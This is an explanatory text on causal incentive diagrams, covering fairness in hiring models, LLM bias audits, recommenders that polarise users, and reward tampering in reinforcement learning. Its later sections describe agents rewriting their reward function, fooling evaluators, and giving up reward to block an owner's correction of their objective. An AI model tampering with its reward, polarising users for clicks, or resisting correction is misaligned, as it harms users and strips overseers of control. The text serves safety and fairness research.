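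The gap between men and women falls from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's, so a check of the overall gap would show an improvement. However, all of the remaining gap comes through the degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' scores. An auditor who had approved degree as a fair basis for decisions would miss this. Methods that block only the paths labelled unfair have the same weakness, because training can move the effect onto a path labelled fair.

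### Unfairness that training adds

Training can also create a gap between groups that is much smaller in the labels or absent from them. Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness and measure it as

introduced variation = |gap in average prediction| − |gap in average label|,

where each gap is the difference between two groups. In the grade example, 66 per cent of one group and 34 per cent of the other get the higher grade, a gap of 0.32. The most accurate yes-or-no predictor follows the school, so it predicts the higher grade for 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. Training has added 0.08 to the gap.

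A classifier can make a small gap between groups far larger. In an example from the paper, 80 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants have maths degrees, and the rest have statistics degrees. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51 per cent of the time and statisticians 49 per cent, so the pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points. A classifier scored on accuracy does best by passing every mathematician and failing every statistician, which widens the gap to 60 percentage points.

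Ashurst and colleagues prove graphical conditions for when introduced variation can occur. If the designer may choose any loss function, a diagram admits it exactly when some requisite input is d-connected to the attribute, which is a very easy condition to meet. The conditions are stricter if the loss function rewards the model for reporting the expected label, as squared error and cross-entropy do. Introduced variation then also requires that the attribute is not an input and is d-connected to the utility given the inputs, which is the graphical condition for the attribute to have value of information.

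In the hiring test, gender has no value of information once the degree is known. A model trained on squared error would report 0.51 and 0.49 and not widen the gap. The same is true in the grade example, where reporting 0.9 and 0.1 gives group averages of 0.66 and 0.34, as in the labels. The benefit disappears if an employer then accepts only applicants who score above 0.5, because this reproduces the all-or-nothing classifier. Accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score would preserve the benefit.

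Squared error is not enough in the example of a music course that ends with a test on which men and women do equally well. A model predicts the final test result from an earlier, biased test. All the men with high aptitude pass the earlier test, but only 90 per cent of the women with high aptitude do, and 5 per cent of people with low aptitude pass regardless of gender. Aptitude and gender both affect the earlier result, which makes it a collider, so observing it makes gender informative about aptitude. A model without gender as an input cannot correct for the bias. Its average prediction is 0.04 lower for women than for men, although the labels have no gap.

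Ashurst and colleagues tested how often these conditions lead to introduced variation by generating random six-variable models that met them, 1,000 for each kind of loss. Introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20 per cent of the models scored on whether answers were right or wrong and in 16 per cent of those with the better-behaved losses. These shares could be different in real hiring data, which do not come from random models.

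### Language models that screen applicants

General-purpose language models that screen résumés were usually not trained to predict job performance, so a diagram of a hiring objective does not describe their training. Audits of such models test whether their decisions respond to race or gender, which is a narrower question than whether there was an incentive to respond.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs against real entry-level job postings, deciding whether each candidate should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American firms.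 Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

A graphical test could not have predicted this reversal, because a response incentive has no direction. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. They point to GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, which had no significant gap on either attribute. Their evidence for the old bias is weak, however, because it relies on a single model from 2023. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites David Rozado's evaluation of 22 models and 70 professions, which also found a preference for women in nearly all models. It notes that other work suggests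 the opposite, and that the direction may depend on how the task is framed.

#### Instructions not to discriminate

Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias from a language model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for bare prompts, then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates, even though every prompt still contained one of four warnings against bias. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the diversity-related phrases from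 the company description made little difference.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the employer was highly selective. The written reasoning did not help detect it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning.

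This limits what we can conclude from the null result for GPT-5.4-mini. Gao and colleagues used a short prompt that didn't describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in older models when they used a similar test.

#### Redaction

In tests, plenty of information about protected attributes survives redaction. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, without names, and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. They tested 18 models. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying gender. Languages were the main clue to ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 on ethnicity with every marker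 present and 0.130 with the languages and other markers removed. The models also tended to favour résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking for an explanation sometimes made the disparities larger.

Tan and colleagues chose the markers from common stereotypes, so the scores show what a model can recover when the clues are strong. Ordinary résumés may contain weaker clues. However, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be recovered from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and an attempt to make the wording gender-neutral. German's grammatical gender allows more of these clues.

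The evidence that models can recover a protected attribute is stronger than the evidence that they act on it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined 41,717 résumé comparisons by nine open-weight models. When the models had to pick a winner, one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times another's, but the difference came from the format and the order of the résumés. Models also tended to prefer the more complete résumé. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and ran each comparison in both orders, which guards against some of these effects. But their neutral résumés lacked a section that the variants had, so the comparisons between demographic groups are more reliable than those with the neutral version.

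#### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender inside the model. At each layer, they averaged the model's activations over texts about Black candidates and over texts about White candidates, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". They did the same for gender. When the model read a résumé, they shifted its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, so that their position along that direction no longer revealed the candidate's group. They found the directions with artificial examples and tested them on real résumés.

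In four open models, the method always brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, in a test that compared two historically Black colleges with two mostly White universities. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders and usually left out detailed job descriptions.

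This kind of editing targets a model that infers race and then acts on the inference. It would not fix the grade predictor, which uses the school as a sign of future grades and never needs to infer race. Even if every trace of race were erased from its internals, race would still affect its predictions through school. The colleges could have been a similar case, since a college also signals prestige and region. But edits aimed at race removed most of the gap there, so Karvonen and Marks argue that race was the main cause.

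The evidence on lending is more limited. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of credit markets by Andreas Fuster and co-authors, which did not involve language models. In that study, machine learning improved predictions but widened disparities between racial groups.

### Whether race can be a cause

Both the response incentive and counterfactual fairness depend on the idea of setting someone's race to a different value. Critics object that nobody can do this, and that a person's race can't be changed in isolation from the rest of their life. Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible even if no one could carry them all out together. For example, changing the name on a job application changes the race the reader perceives.

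This reply is strong for the audits, where the name is actually changed and anyone can repeat the experiment. It is weaker for a causal arrow such as the one from race to school, where the modeller has to decide which parts of a person's history would have been different. Kusner and colleagues concede that counterfactual assumptions generally cannot be tested, even by experimenting on every variable, and recommend treating such models as provisional. Ashurst and colleagues add that even defining the groups raises practical and ethical difficulties.

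Someone who rejects the idea of intervening on race can still use part of the analysis. Introduced variation compares group averages, so it involves no intervention, and value of information doesn't require a causal diagram. But they couldn't use the response incentive or the fairness theorem that depends on it.

### When blindness harms the protected group

In the music example, hiding gender from the model hurts women as a group. A woman who failed the biased early test gets a prediction of 0.10 from a model that doesn't know her gender, but 0.14 from one that does and can allow for the bias. Ashurst and colleagues prove more generally that, for losses like squared error, training has no incentive to add to the gap between groups once the attribute is an input.

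The remedy helps some women but lowers the score of those who passed the early test from 0.905 to 0.903, because a pass is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude for women than for men. A talented woman could reasonably call this unfair. The remedy also doesn't correct bias in the labels, and a more accurate model of biased labels will reproduce that bias more faithfully.

Adding the attribute to the inputs creates a direct path from it to the decision, so the diagram now admits a response incentive wherever the attribute is a requisite input. But a particular model may not have one. In a linear version of the insurance example, Kusner and colleagues show that a regression on both car colour and race is counterfactually fair, whereas a regression on colour alone is not. The first regression uses race to subtract the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to aggression. If someone changed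 a driver's race, this correction would offset the change in the preference for red, and the price would stay the same.

A rule that bans the attribute would therefore forbid the fair insurer and allow the unfair one. The case for a ban is practical, because a ban is easy to check, while the correction works only if the model of how race affects the other inputs is right.

### Auditing with data the classifier must not use

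To measure a gap between groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. The attribute can still be kept from the classifier, because the auditor can hold the data without any link from it to the decision. The need for such audits is growing. Gao and colleagues note that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

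European law makes the audit harder because it restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act already covered the use of such data to detect bias, according to the law firm Kennedys. In 2025 the European Commission proposed letting providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use the data, with safeguards, to detect and correct bias, according to a Council of the EU document. The EU's data protection bodies responded in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and that the law should clearly limit its scope, the National Law Review reported.

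The amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes them as extending the legal basis for processing sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary for bias detection and mitigation". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026) lists a new Article 4a among the exceptions to the principle that the Act leaves EU data protection law unchanged. The Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and the amendments delay the duties on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

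A developer in Europe thus has a broader legal basis for testing a classifier with data on ethnicity, provided the test really needs the data. It is less clear whether that basis would cover the remedy from the music example, in which the deployed classifier receives the attribute. An audit can use a sample of applicants, but the remedy requires the ethnicity or gender of every applicant the system assesses, which is harder to defend as strictly necessary.

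## Variables a system would use as a means

A classifier that predicts grades doesn't change them, so its designer mostly has to worry about information. A recommender or a robot also changes its surroundings, and some of those changes raise its score. A variable has *value of control* if the system would gain from being able to set how the variable behaves. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its decision affects utility through that variable.

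### Replacing the rule behind a variable

The interventions used so far fix a variable at one value, which is often a poor way to control it. If the step count in the fitness example always read "high", it would give the calorie program no information, and the program's best expected utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. A step count that closely followed the user's activity would be more useful.

A soft intervention can represent this kind of control. It replaces the rule that produces a variable with a new rule, which can use the same inputs as the old one but no others. Write g for the new rule and U_g for the total utility under it. In the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a variable has positive value of control if

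max E[U_g], over all policies and all rules g > max E[U], over all policies.

The value of control is the difference between the two sides. It is never negative, because the new rule can be the same as the old one.

In the fitness example, a rule that made the step count match activity exactly would raise the best expected utility from 0.8 to 1, so the step count has a value of control of 0.2. The distance estimate has no value of control because its only input is the step count. The program already has the step count, so no new rule could make the estimate more useful.

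Physical activity also has a value of control of 0.2. If the program could set activity, it could make users predictable and always give the right advice. Making every user inactive would work as well as making every user active, because the program's utility depends only on whether the advice fits, not on users' health.

### The graphical test

A diagram with one decision admits value of control for a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to a utility node. Decision analysts have known since Ross Shachter's work in 1986 that the variable must be upstream of utility. Using the minimal reduction makes the test stricter. For example, the full fitness diagram has a path from the distance estimate through the advice to fitness, but the minimal reduction does not.

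To see why the test is sound, suppose the minimal reduction has no path from X to utility. Give the system any new rule for X, together with the best policy for that rule. Some equally good policy ignores the non-requisite observations, and under that policy X has no effect on utility. Switching X back to its old rule therefore leaves utility unchanged, so the system could have done equally well without control of X. Everitt and colleagues show that the test is also complete. If there is a path, then for some choice of numbers in the model, controlling X either changes utility directly or brings more useful information to the decision.

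### Control that improves information

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues separated two reasons a system might have for controlling a variable, based on whether the path from the variable to utility passes through the system's decision. If the path avoids the decision, the system could use the variable to raise utility directly, for example by increasing a user's physical activity. If the path passes through the decision, controlling the variable may instead give the system better information.

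Their example of control for information is the tracker's firmware. If an update raised the accuracy of the step count from 80 to 95 per cent, the best expected utility would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, even though the firmware affects fitness only through the advice.

To be worth controlling for information, a variable needs both a path through the decision and an open path between it and utility that does not simply follow the arrows forward. For the firmware, the second path runs forward to the step count, back to activity and forward again to fitness. This path is open because the program observes the step count, which is a collider on it.

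A user may object to how a system gets better information. A calorie program could also improve its data by turning on the phone's location sensor. If the sensor and the firmware both feed into the step count, the graphical test flags them for the same reason, and it does not show which of the two changes the user would accept.

### Where knowing and controlling come apart

Variables that are worth controlling are often worth observing too, but the 2019 paper gives two exceptions. In one, the program already has full information about the tracker's firmware. Information about the tracker's designer would then be useless, because the designer affects the step count only through the firmware. But a more skilled designer could have made a better tracker, so the designer's skill has value of control but no value of information.

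The other exception is dirty gym clothes. Exercise can dirty a user's clothes even if the user doesn't wear the tracker in the gym, so seeing the clothes would help the program estimate activity that the step count misses. The clothes therefore have value of information, but they have no value of control because dirtying them by hand wouldn't make anyone fitter.

If the designer adds an input, a variable can become worth controlling when it wasn't before. For example, if the program could observe the clothes, arrows would lead from the clothes to the advice and from the advice to fitness. The diagram would then admit value of control for the clothes, because the program could benefit if they became a more reliable sign of exercise.

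### Variables the system cannot affect

In the 2021 paper's diagram of a content recommender, a user's original opinions inform a model of those opinions, which the recommender uses to choose posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, which then affect how much the user clicks. The objective is clicks. In the minimal reduction, every variable other than the decision leads to clicks, so the diagram admits value of control for all of them. This test therefore flags even the original opinions and the model, though the recommender's choice of posts can't affect either.

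If the diagram is accurate, a flag on such a variable has no practical consequence. The recommender might get more clicks if its users had started out with different opinions, but it can't change those initial opinions. But diagrams are only approximations. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game environment run arbitrary code. A designer diagramming that game would probably not have drawn arrows from the player's moves to the program itself. Designers can use value of control on variables that seem out of reach to see where a missing arrow would matter most.

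### The instrumental control incentive

Only variables that the decision can affect can have an instrumental control incentive. The definition uses the nested potential response U(X(D=d)), the utility if X took the value it would have under decision d while the actual decision affected everything else as usual.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some set of observations, every optimal policy satisfies

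E[U(X(D=d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations], for some decision d.

We can picture the decision as sending two messages, one to X and one to the rest of the environment. If changing only the message to X changes expected utility, then X carries part of the decision's effect on utility. Judea Pearl calls this part the "natural indirect effect".

A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if the arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to a utility node. Without such a path, the two sides of the condition are equal, because either the decision can't affect X, so X(D=d) is the same as X, or X can't affect utility. If there is such a path, we can let the decision be 0 or 1 and let each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that utility equals the decision. The best decision is then 1, and holding X at the value it would have had under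 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0.

This test doesn't need the minimal reduction. The arrows in a diagram cannot form a loop, so nothing downstream of a system's only decision can be an input to that decision. A system with a single decision therefore cannot use it to improve the information that decision is based on. A program that decides this week whether to update the firmware and gives advice next week could do so, but its diagram has two decisions.

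### A recommender that polarises its users

In the recommender diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the choice of posts to utility. The incentive to influence clicks is trivial because clicks are the objective. The incentive to influence opinions is the concern, since the designers want posts that suit the user's interests and don't want the system to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

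Suppose the recommender shows either political posts, which polarise the user, or apolitical posts, which leave the user calm. The table gives the probability of a click for each combination.

| Posts shown | Polarised user | Calm user |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The recommender can show either political posts, which polarise the user and get a click rate of 0.8, or apolitical posts, which leave the user calm and get 0.5. Its best policy is therefore to show political posts. The test for an instrumental control incentive is to keep the political posts but hold the user's opinion at what apolitical posts would have produced. The click rate then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

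We can also use these numbers to split the 0.3 advantage of political posts over apolitical ones into two parts. Political posts lose 0.2 because calm users like them less, and gain 0.5 because they polarise the user. If the posts had no effect on opinion, the recommender would do better with apolitical ones.

The value of control for opinion is zero in this model because the recommender already achieves the best combination in the table, so setting opinions directly would add nothing. Every diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits value of control for it, but with particular numbers, as here, the incentive can exist without any value of control. If polarised users clicked on apolitical posts with probability 0.9, opinion would also have a value of control of 0.1, because the recommender would gain from polarising users by some other means and then showing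 them apolitical posts.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that a real recommender might benefit from making its users more emotional, because their clicks may then be easier to predict. Posts that provoke strong emotions could therefore raise the click rate later. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of a recommender trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more consistently. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists. It is weaker evidence about real audiences, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond.

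One proposed redesign rewards the recommender for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. However, *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that a model trained on past clicks may bring the incentive back.

### Side effects and costs

A system can change something predictably without having an incentive to change it. Suppose the political posts also cause arguments between users and their families, and these arguments have no effect on clicks. Every optimal policy would cause arguments, but the system would have no instrumental control incentive on them, because no path of arrows leads from arguments to clicks. The arguments would be a side effect, which may do a lot of harm even though the system gains nothing through it.

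The definition can also flag a variable when the system's effect on it lowers the system's expected utility, because the condition requires expected utility to change but doesn't specify the direction. Suppose a recommender chooses between short videos, which don't tire the user and get clicks with probability 0.5, and long ones, which tire the user but still get clicks with probability 0.7. The best policy is to show long videos. If the user stayed as untired as short videos would leave them, the click rate for long videos would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on tiredness, even though tiring the user reduces clicks.

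A designer can tell such an unwanted side effect from a means by working out what the system would do if its decision could not affect the variable. The video recommender would still show long videos. The post recommender would switch to apolitical posts, so polarising the user is part of the reason it chooses political ones. This check requires numbers because the graph alone does not distinguish the two cases.

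### Intention

Philosophers and lawyers also distinguish the outcomes someone intended from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention for AI systems, using the same structural models as the work on incentives. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

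For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He also knew the car would burn, but he doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. This corresponds to direct intent in law. Indirect intent is broader and also covers side effects that are almost certain.

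The full definition has two refinements. Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore looks for a smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if they were guaranteed. This set includes all three benefits but leaves out the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives. The other refinement counts an outcome only in the cases where it gave the agent a reason to act. For a policy π and an alternative policy π′, the main condition is

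E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the intended outcomes held at what π would produce].

These calculations use the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect, so an agent cannot intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacked this property. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends this outcome because it is the best possible one, even though nothing it shows affects whether the user falls asleep. Value of control also flags variables the agent cannot influence, for much the same reason.

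#### Where intention and incentive differ

Intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical test. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and that whenever such a path exists, the agent intends the outcome for some choice of the model's parameters. Both concepts also cover intermediate steps. A robot that needs beans to make coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them.

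Depending on the numbers, a system can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending to influence it. The post recommender has such an incentive on opinion, but if its utility is the click rate, it does not intend to polarise the user under the 2024 definition. Even if the user were guaranteed to be polarised, apolitical posts would get a click rate of only 0.6, which is still worse than 0.8. Likewise, if a tired user clicks on short videos with probability 0.4, guaranteeing tiredness would not make short videos as good as long ones, so the video recommender does not intend to tire the user.

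The result for tiredness seems right, but the result for polarisation seems too lenient. The post recommender would stop showing political posts if they stopped polarising people, and most people would take that as a sign that polarisation was part of the plan. Intention is defined by what would happen if the outcome were guaranteed, while the incentive depends on what would happen if the decision affected the variable differently. A designer who wants to protect users' opinions should pay more attention to the incentive.

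A system can also intend an outcome even when there is no instrumental control incentive on it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that knows whether each user prefers comedy or drama. The user watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive, so showing either kind of content always succeeds. Suppose we add a variable for whether the user feels a craving to watch. There is no instrumental control incentive on this variable, because one optimal policy is to match the user's taste, which succeeds without a craving. But a system that had learned to show addictive content could still intend to create a craving, because if the craving were guaranteed, showing comedy to a user who prefers drama would work just as well.

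An incentive exists only if every optimal policy uses the variable as a means, whereas an intention is a property of one particular policy. A designer who uses the numbers to rule out an incentive therefore can't conclude that the trained system won't use the variable as a means. The graphical test still flags the craving, because the arrows lead from the content to the craving and from the craving to watching.

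#### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that an observer can apply without knowing what the system values. The observer makes an outcome happen regardless of what the system does and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. In CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, the coin is normally at the far right of each level. Earlier researchers trained an agent on these levels and then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end. An agent trained with coins in varied places no longer headed for the end once it had the coin.

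By this test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour. Yet every optimal policy in its training levels had to get the coin to succeed, so a diagram of the training would correctly show an instrumental control incentive on getting the coin. The agent had learned a policy that was good enough in training without adopting getting the coin as a means to success.

The test is harder to apply to language models. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin instead. The change is consistent with GPT-4 intending to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make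 explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it other information, so a change in its answer is weak evidence of intention.

### The four tests

The four graphical criteria below apply to diagrams with one decision, D. X is the variable being tested, and V\* is the best achievable expected utility.

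| Test | Question | Formal condition | Graphical criterion | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the system gain from observing X before deciding? | V\* is higher with a link from X to D than without it | X is not downstream of D, and is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the other observations | Finding inputs and hidden facts that the system has reason to use or infer |
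| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | Under every optimal policy, D(X=x) ≠ D for some x in some case | The arrows lead from X to D in the minimal reduction | Checking for unfair effects of a protected attribute, or for a response to a stop button |
| Value of control | Would the system gain from setting how X behaves? | V\* is higher if the system can also choose the rule for X | The arrows lead from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction | Finding variables that need protection if the system might have an unplanned route to them |
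| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | Given some observations, under every optimal policy, E[U(X(D=d))] ≠ E[U] for some d | The arrows lead from D to X and from X to a utility node | Checking whether the system has reason to influence a user's opinions or its own reward mechanism |

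## Keeping a reinforcement learning agent away from its reward mechanism

A reinforcement learning agent's reward comes from equipment in the same world as the agent. If the agent's actions can affect that equipment, the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the equipment to utility, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the equipment. The agent could then gain reward by changing how its reward is calculated, just as the recommender in the previous section could gain clicks by changing its users' opinions.

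### The reward process

Suppose a robot's owner wants it to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. A camera serves as the robot's sensor, and software turns the recording into an input, such as a count of the objects in the goal area. A program called the implemented reward function converts this input into a number, the observed reward, which the robot is trained to maximise. Many systems also learn their reward function from feedback, such as the owner's ratings. Together these parts make up the reward process.

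The intended reward is the score the robot would get if the process measured exactly what the owner wants. The robot never receives this score, so a designer who looks only at the observed reward can miss a failure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this distinction into a set of small test environments. Each has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended.

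Observed reward can be high while intended reward is low, even if the reward process works exactly as built. If the program gave a point each time a diamond entered the goal area, the robot could carry one diamond in and out forever. This is reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, the robot changes the reward process itself, for example by editing the program or covering the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes tampering as changing the objective to match reality, where an agent would normally do the reverse.

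Some cases are hard to classify as either tampering or gaming. One agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that it seemed to a human evaluator to be holding the object. Everitt and Hutter count this as tampering with the input to the reward. But the agent did nothing to the camera or the evaluator, so it could equally be gaming a reward that depended on appearances. The classification affects the choice of remedy, because a better reward function can fix gaming but won't stop an agent that can rewrite its reward function.

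The path the owner wants the robot to use runs from its actions through the state of the world to the observed reward. Each kind of tampering uses a different path:

| What the agent changes | Path that creates the incentive | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Action → reward function → observed reward | An agent that receives wireless updates writes one that always gives maximum reward |
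| Feedback | Action → feedback → reward function → observed reward | A robot that its owner trains with a button on its head bangs its head against a wall |
| Input | Action → sensor → input → observed reward | A self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination |

The agent acts many times in these tasks, so some paths to reward pass through its later actions. Everitt and Hutter don't count those paths as tampering incentives, because the agent can gain only better information through them, as with the fitness tracker's firmware.

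### Rewriting the reward function

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a simple environment of square tiles, that contains three rocks and one diamond. At each step the agent receives

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The two settings start at θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1, which match the owner's wishes. Each setting has its own tile in the grid, and stepping on the tile flips the setting between 1 and −1. The tiles represent a reward program on a computer that the agent can reach.

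Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and moving objects takes no time. The agent could keep the diamond in the goal area throughout, or spend two steps changing θ_rock to 1 and keep the three rocks there for the other eight.

| Plan | Observed reward | Reward under the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond for ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Change the setting, then three rocks for eight steps | 24 | −24 |

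A standard agent maximises observed reward, so it prefers the rocks. Adding the diamond to them would raise observed reward further, to 32, but earn −16 under the original reward function.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran an experiment on a similar gridworld where the agent could push around the words that described its reward. A standard agent quickly learned to earn more reward by changing the description and collecting rocks. At the time, they thought most reinforcement learning agents outside such toy environments were incapable of this kind of tampering, but language-model agents have since made that judgement out of date. Animals can behave similarly. In a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode pressed it so persistently that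 they forgot to eat and sleep.

### Scoring future states by the current function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Before acting, the agent predicts the states that each possible plan would lead to, and scores them with the reward function it has now. If S_k is the state at step k and Θ_k is the reward function at that step, the agent at step t maximises

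Σ R(S_k; Θ_t) instead of Σ R(S_k; Θ_k), summed over future steps k.

Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. It removes the arrows from future reward functions to the reward the agent maximises. The current function still affects that reward, but it is already in place when the agent acts, so the agent cannot change it. In the example, the agent scores the diamond plan at 10 and the rock plan at −24, so it does not change the settings.

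The agent needs a way to look up the reward for any hypothetical state without visiting it. Everitt and Hutter call this query access. It should often be feasible because the reward function is usually a computer program, but the program has to accept states in the form the agent uses.

Learning to predict reward from past experience is not a safe substitute. If an agent steps on the rock tile by accident a few times, a good predictive model will learn that rocks bring reward after the agent steps there. An agent that plans with this model will then have an incentive to step on the tile deliberately. A designer could easily confuse the two methods because both score imagined futures.

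Everitt and colleagues also tested an agent that did not plan ahead with a model. It learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could get into the goal area, and acted on whichever estimate matched the current reward description. It earned less observed reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds. This confirms that the principle can work in a learning system, though in this task the designers could list in advance everything the reward might depend on.

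#### Anticipating a change of objective

An agent that always uses its current reward function may have a different objective after that function is updated. It could spend the morning bringing rocks to the goal area and the afternoon removing them. Economists and decision theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent. The designer has to choose whether the agent accounts for these changes when it plans.

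Suppose the diamond is in the goal area and the owner will reverse both settings after five steps. After the reversal, the agent would replace the diamond with the three rocks. An agent that anticipates this and uses its current reward function to evaluate the outcome expects 5 points from the diamond and −15 from the rocks, a total of −10. If it could lock the owner out, it would expect 10 points, so it would give up as many as 20 points to stop the owner from correcting it.

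In the diagram, this incentive follows the path from the agent's action to the next reward function, then to the next action, the next state and the reward. A path through one of the agent's own actions would normally rule out a tampering incentive, but the next action serves a different objective, so Everitt and Hutter treat it as if another agent had chosen it. Their analysis supports Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems would have reason to preserve their objectives.

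The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It expects 10 points whether or not the owner can reverse the settings, so it gains nothing by locking the owner out. But this assumption can be false, and acting on it can lower the agent's score by the original function. Suppose that crossing the rock tile would get the diamond to the goal area one step sooner, giving nine steps of reward instead of eight. The agent takes the shortcut because it ignores the change to its objective. Its new function then rewards it for rocks, and if it keeps three of them in the goal area for the last six steps, it ends with 9 − 18 = −9 by the original function. An agent that anticipated the change would go round the tile and earn 8.

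| | Anticipates changes to its function | Ignores changes to its function |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's corrections | Has an incentive to prevent them | Has no incentive to prevent them |
| Accidents and outside attackers | Has an incentive to protect its function | Has no incentive to protect its function |

The training algorithm may determine whether an agent anticipates changes or ignores them, without the designer noticing. SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, tends to produce agents that anticipate changes. Q-learning, which assumes the next action will be the best one by current estimates, tends to produce agents that ignore them.

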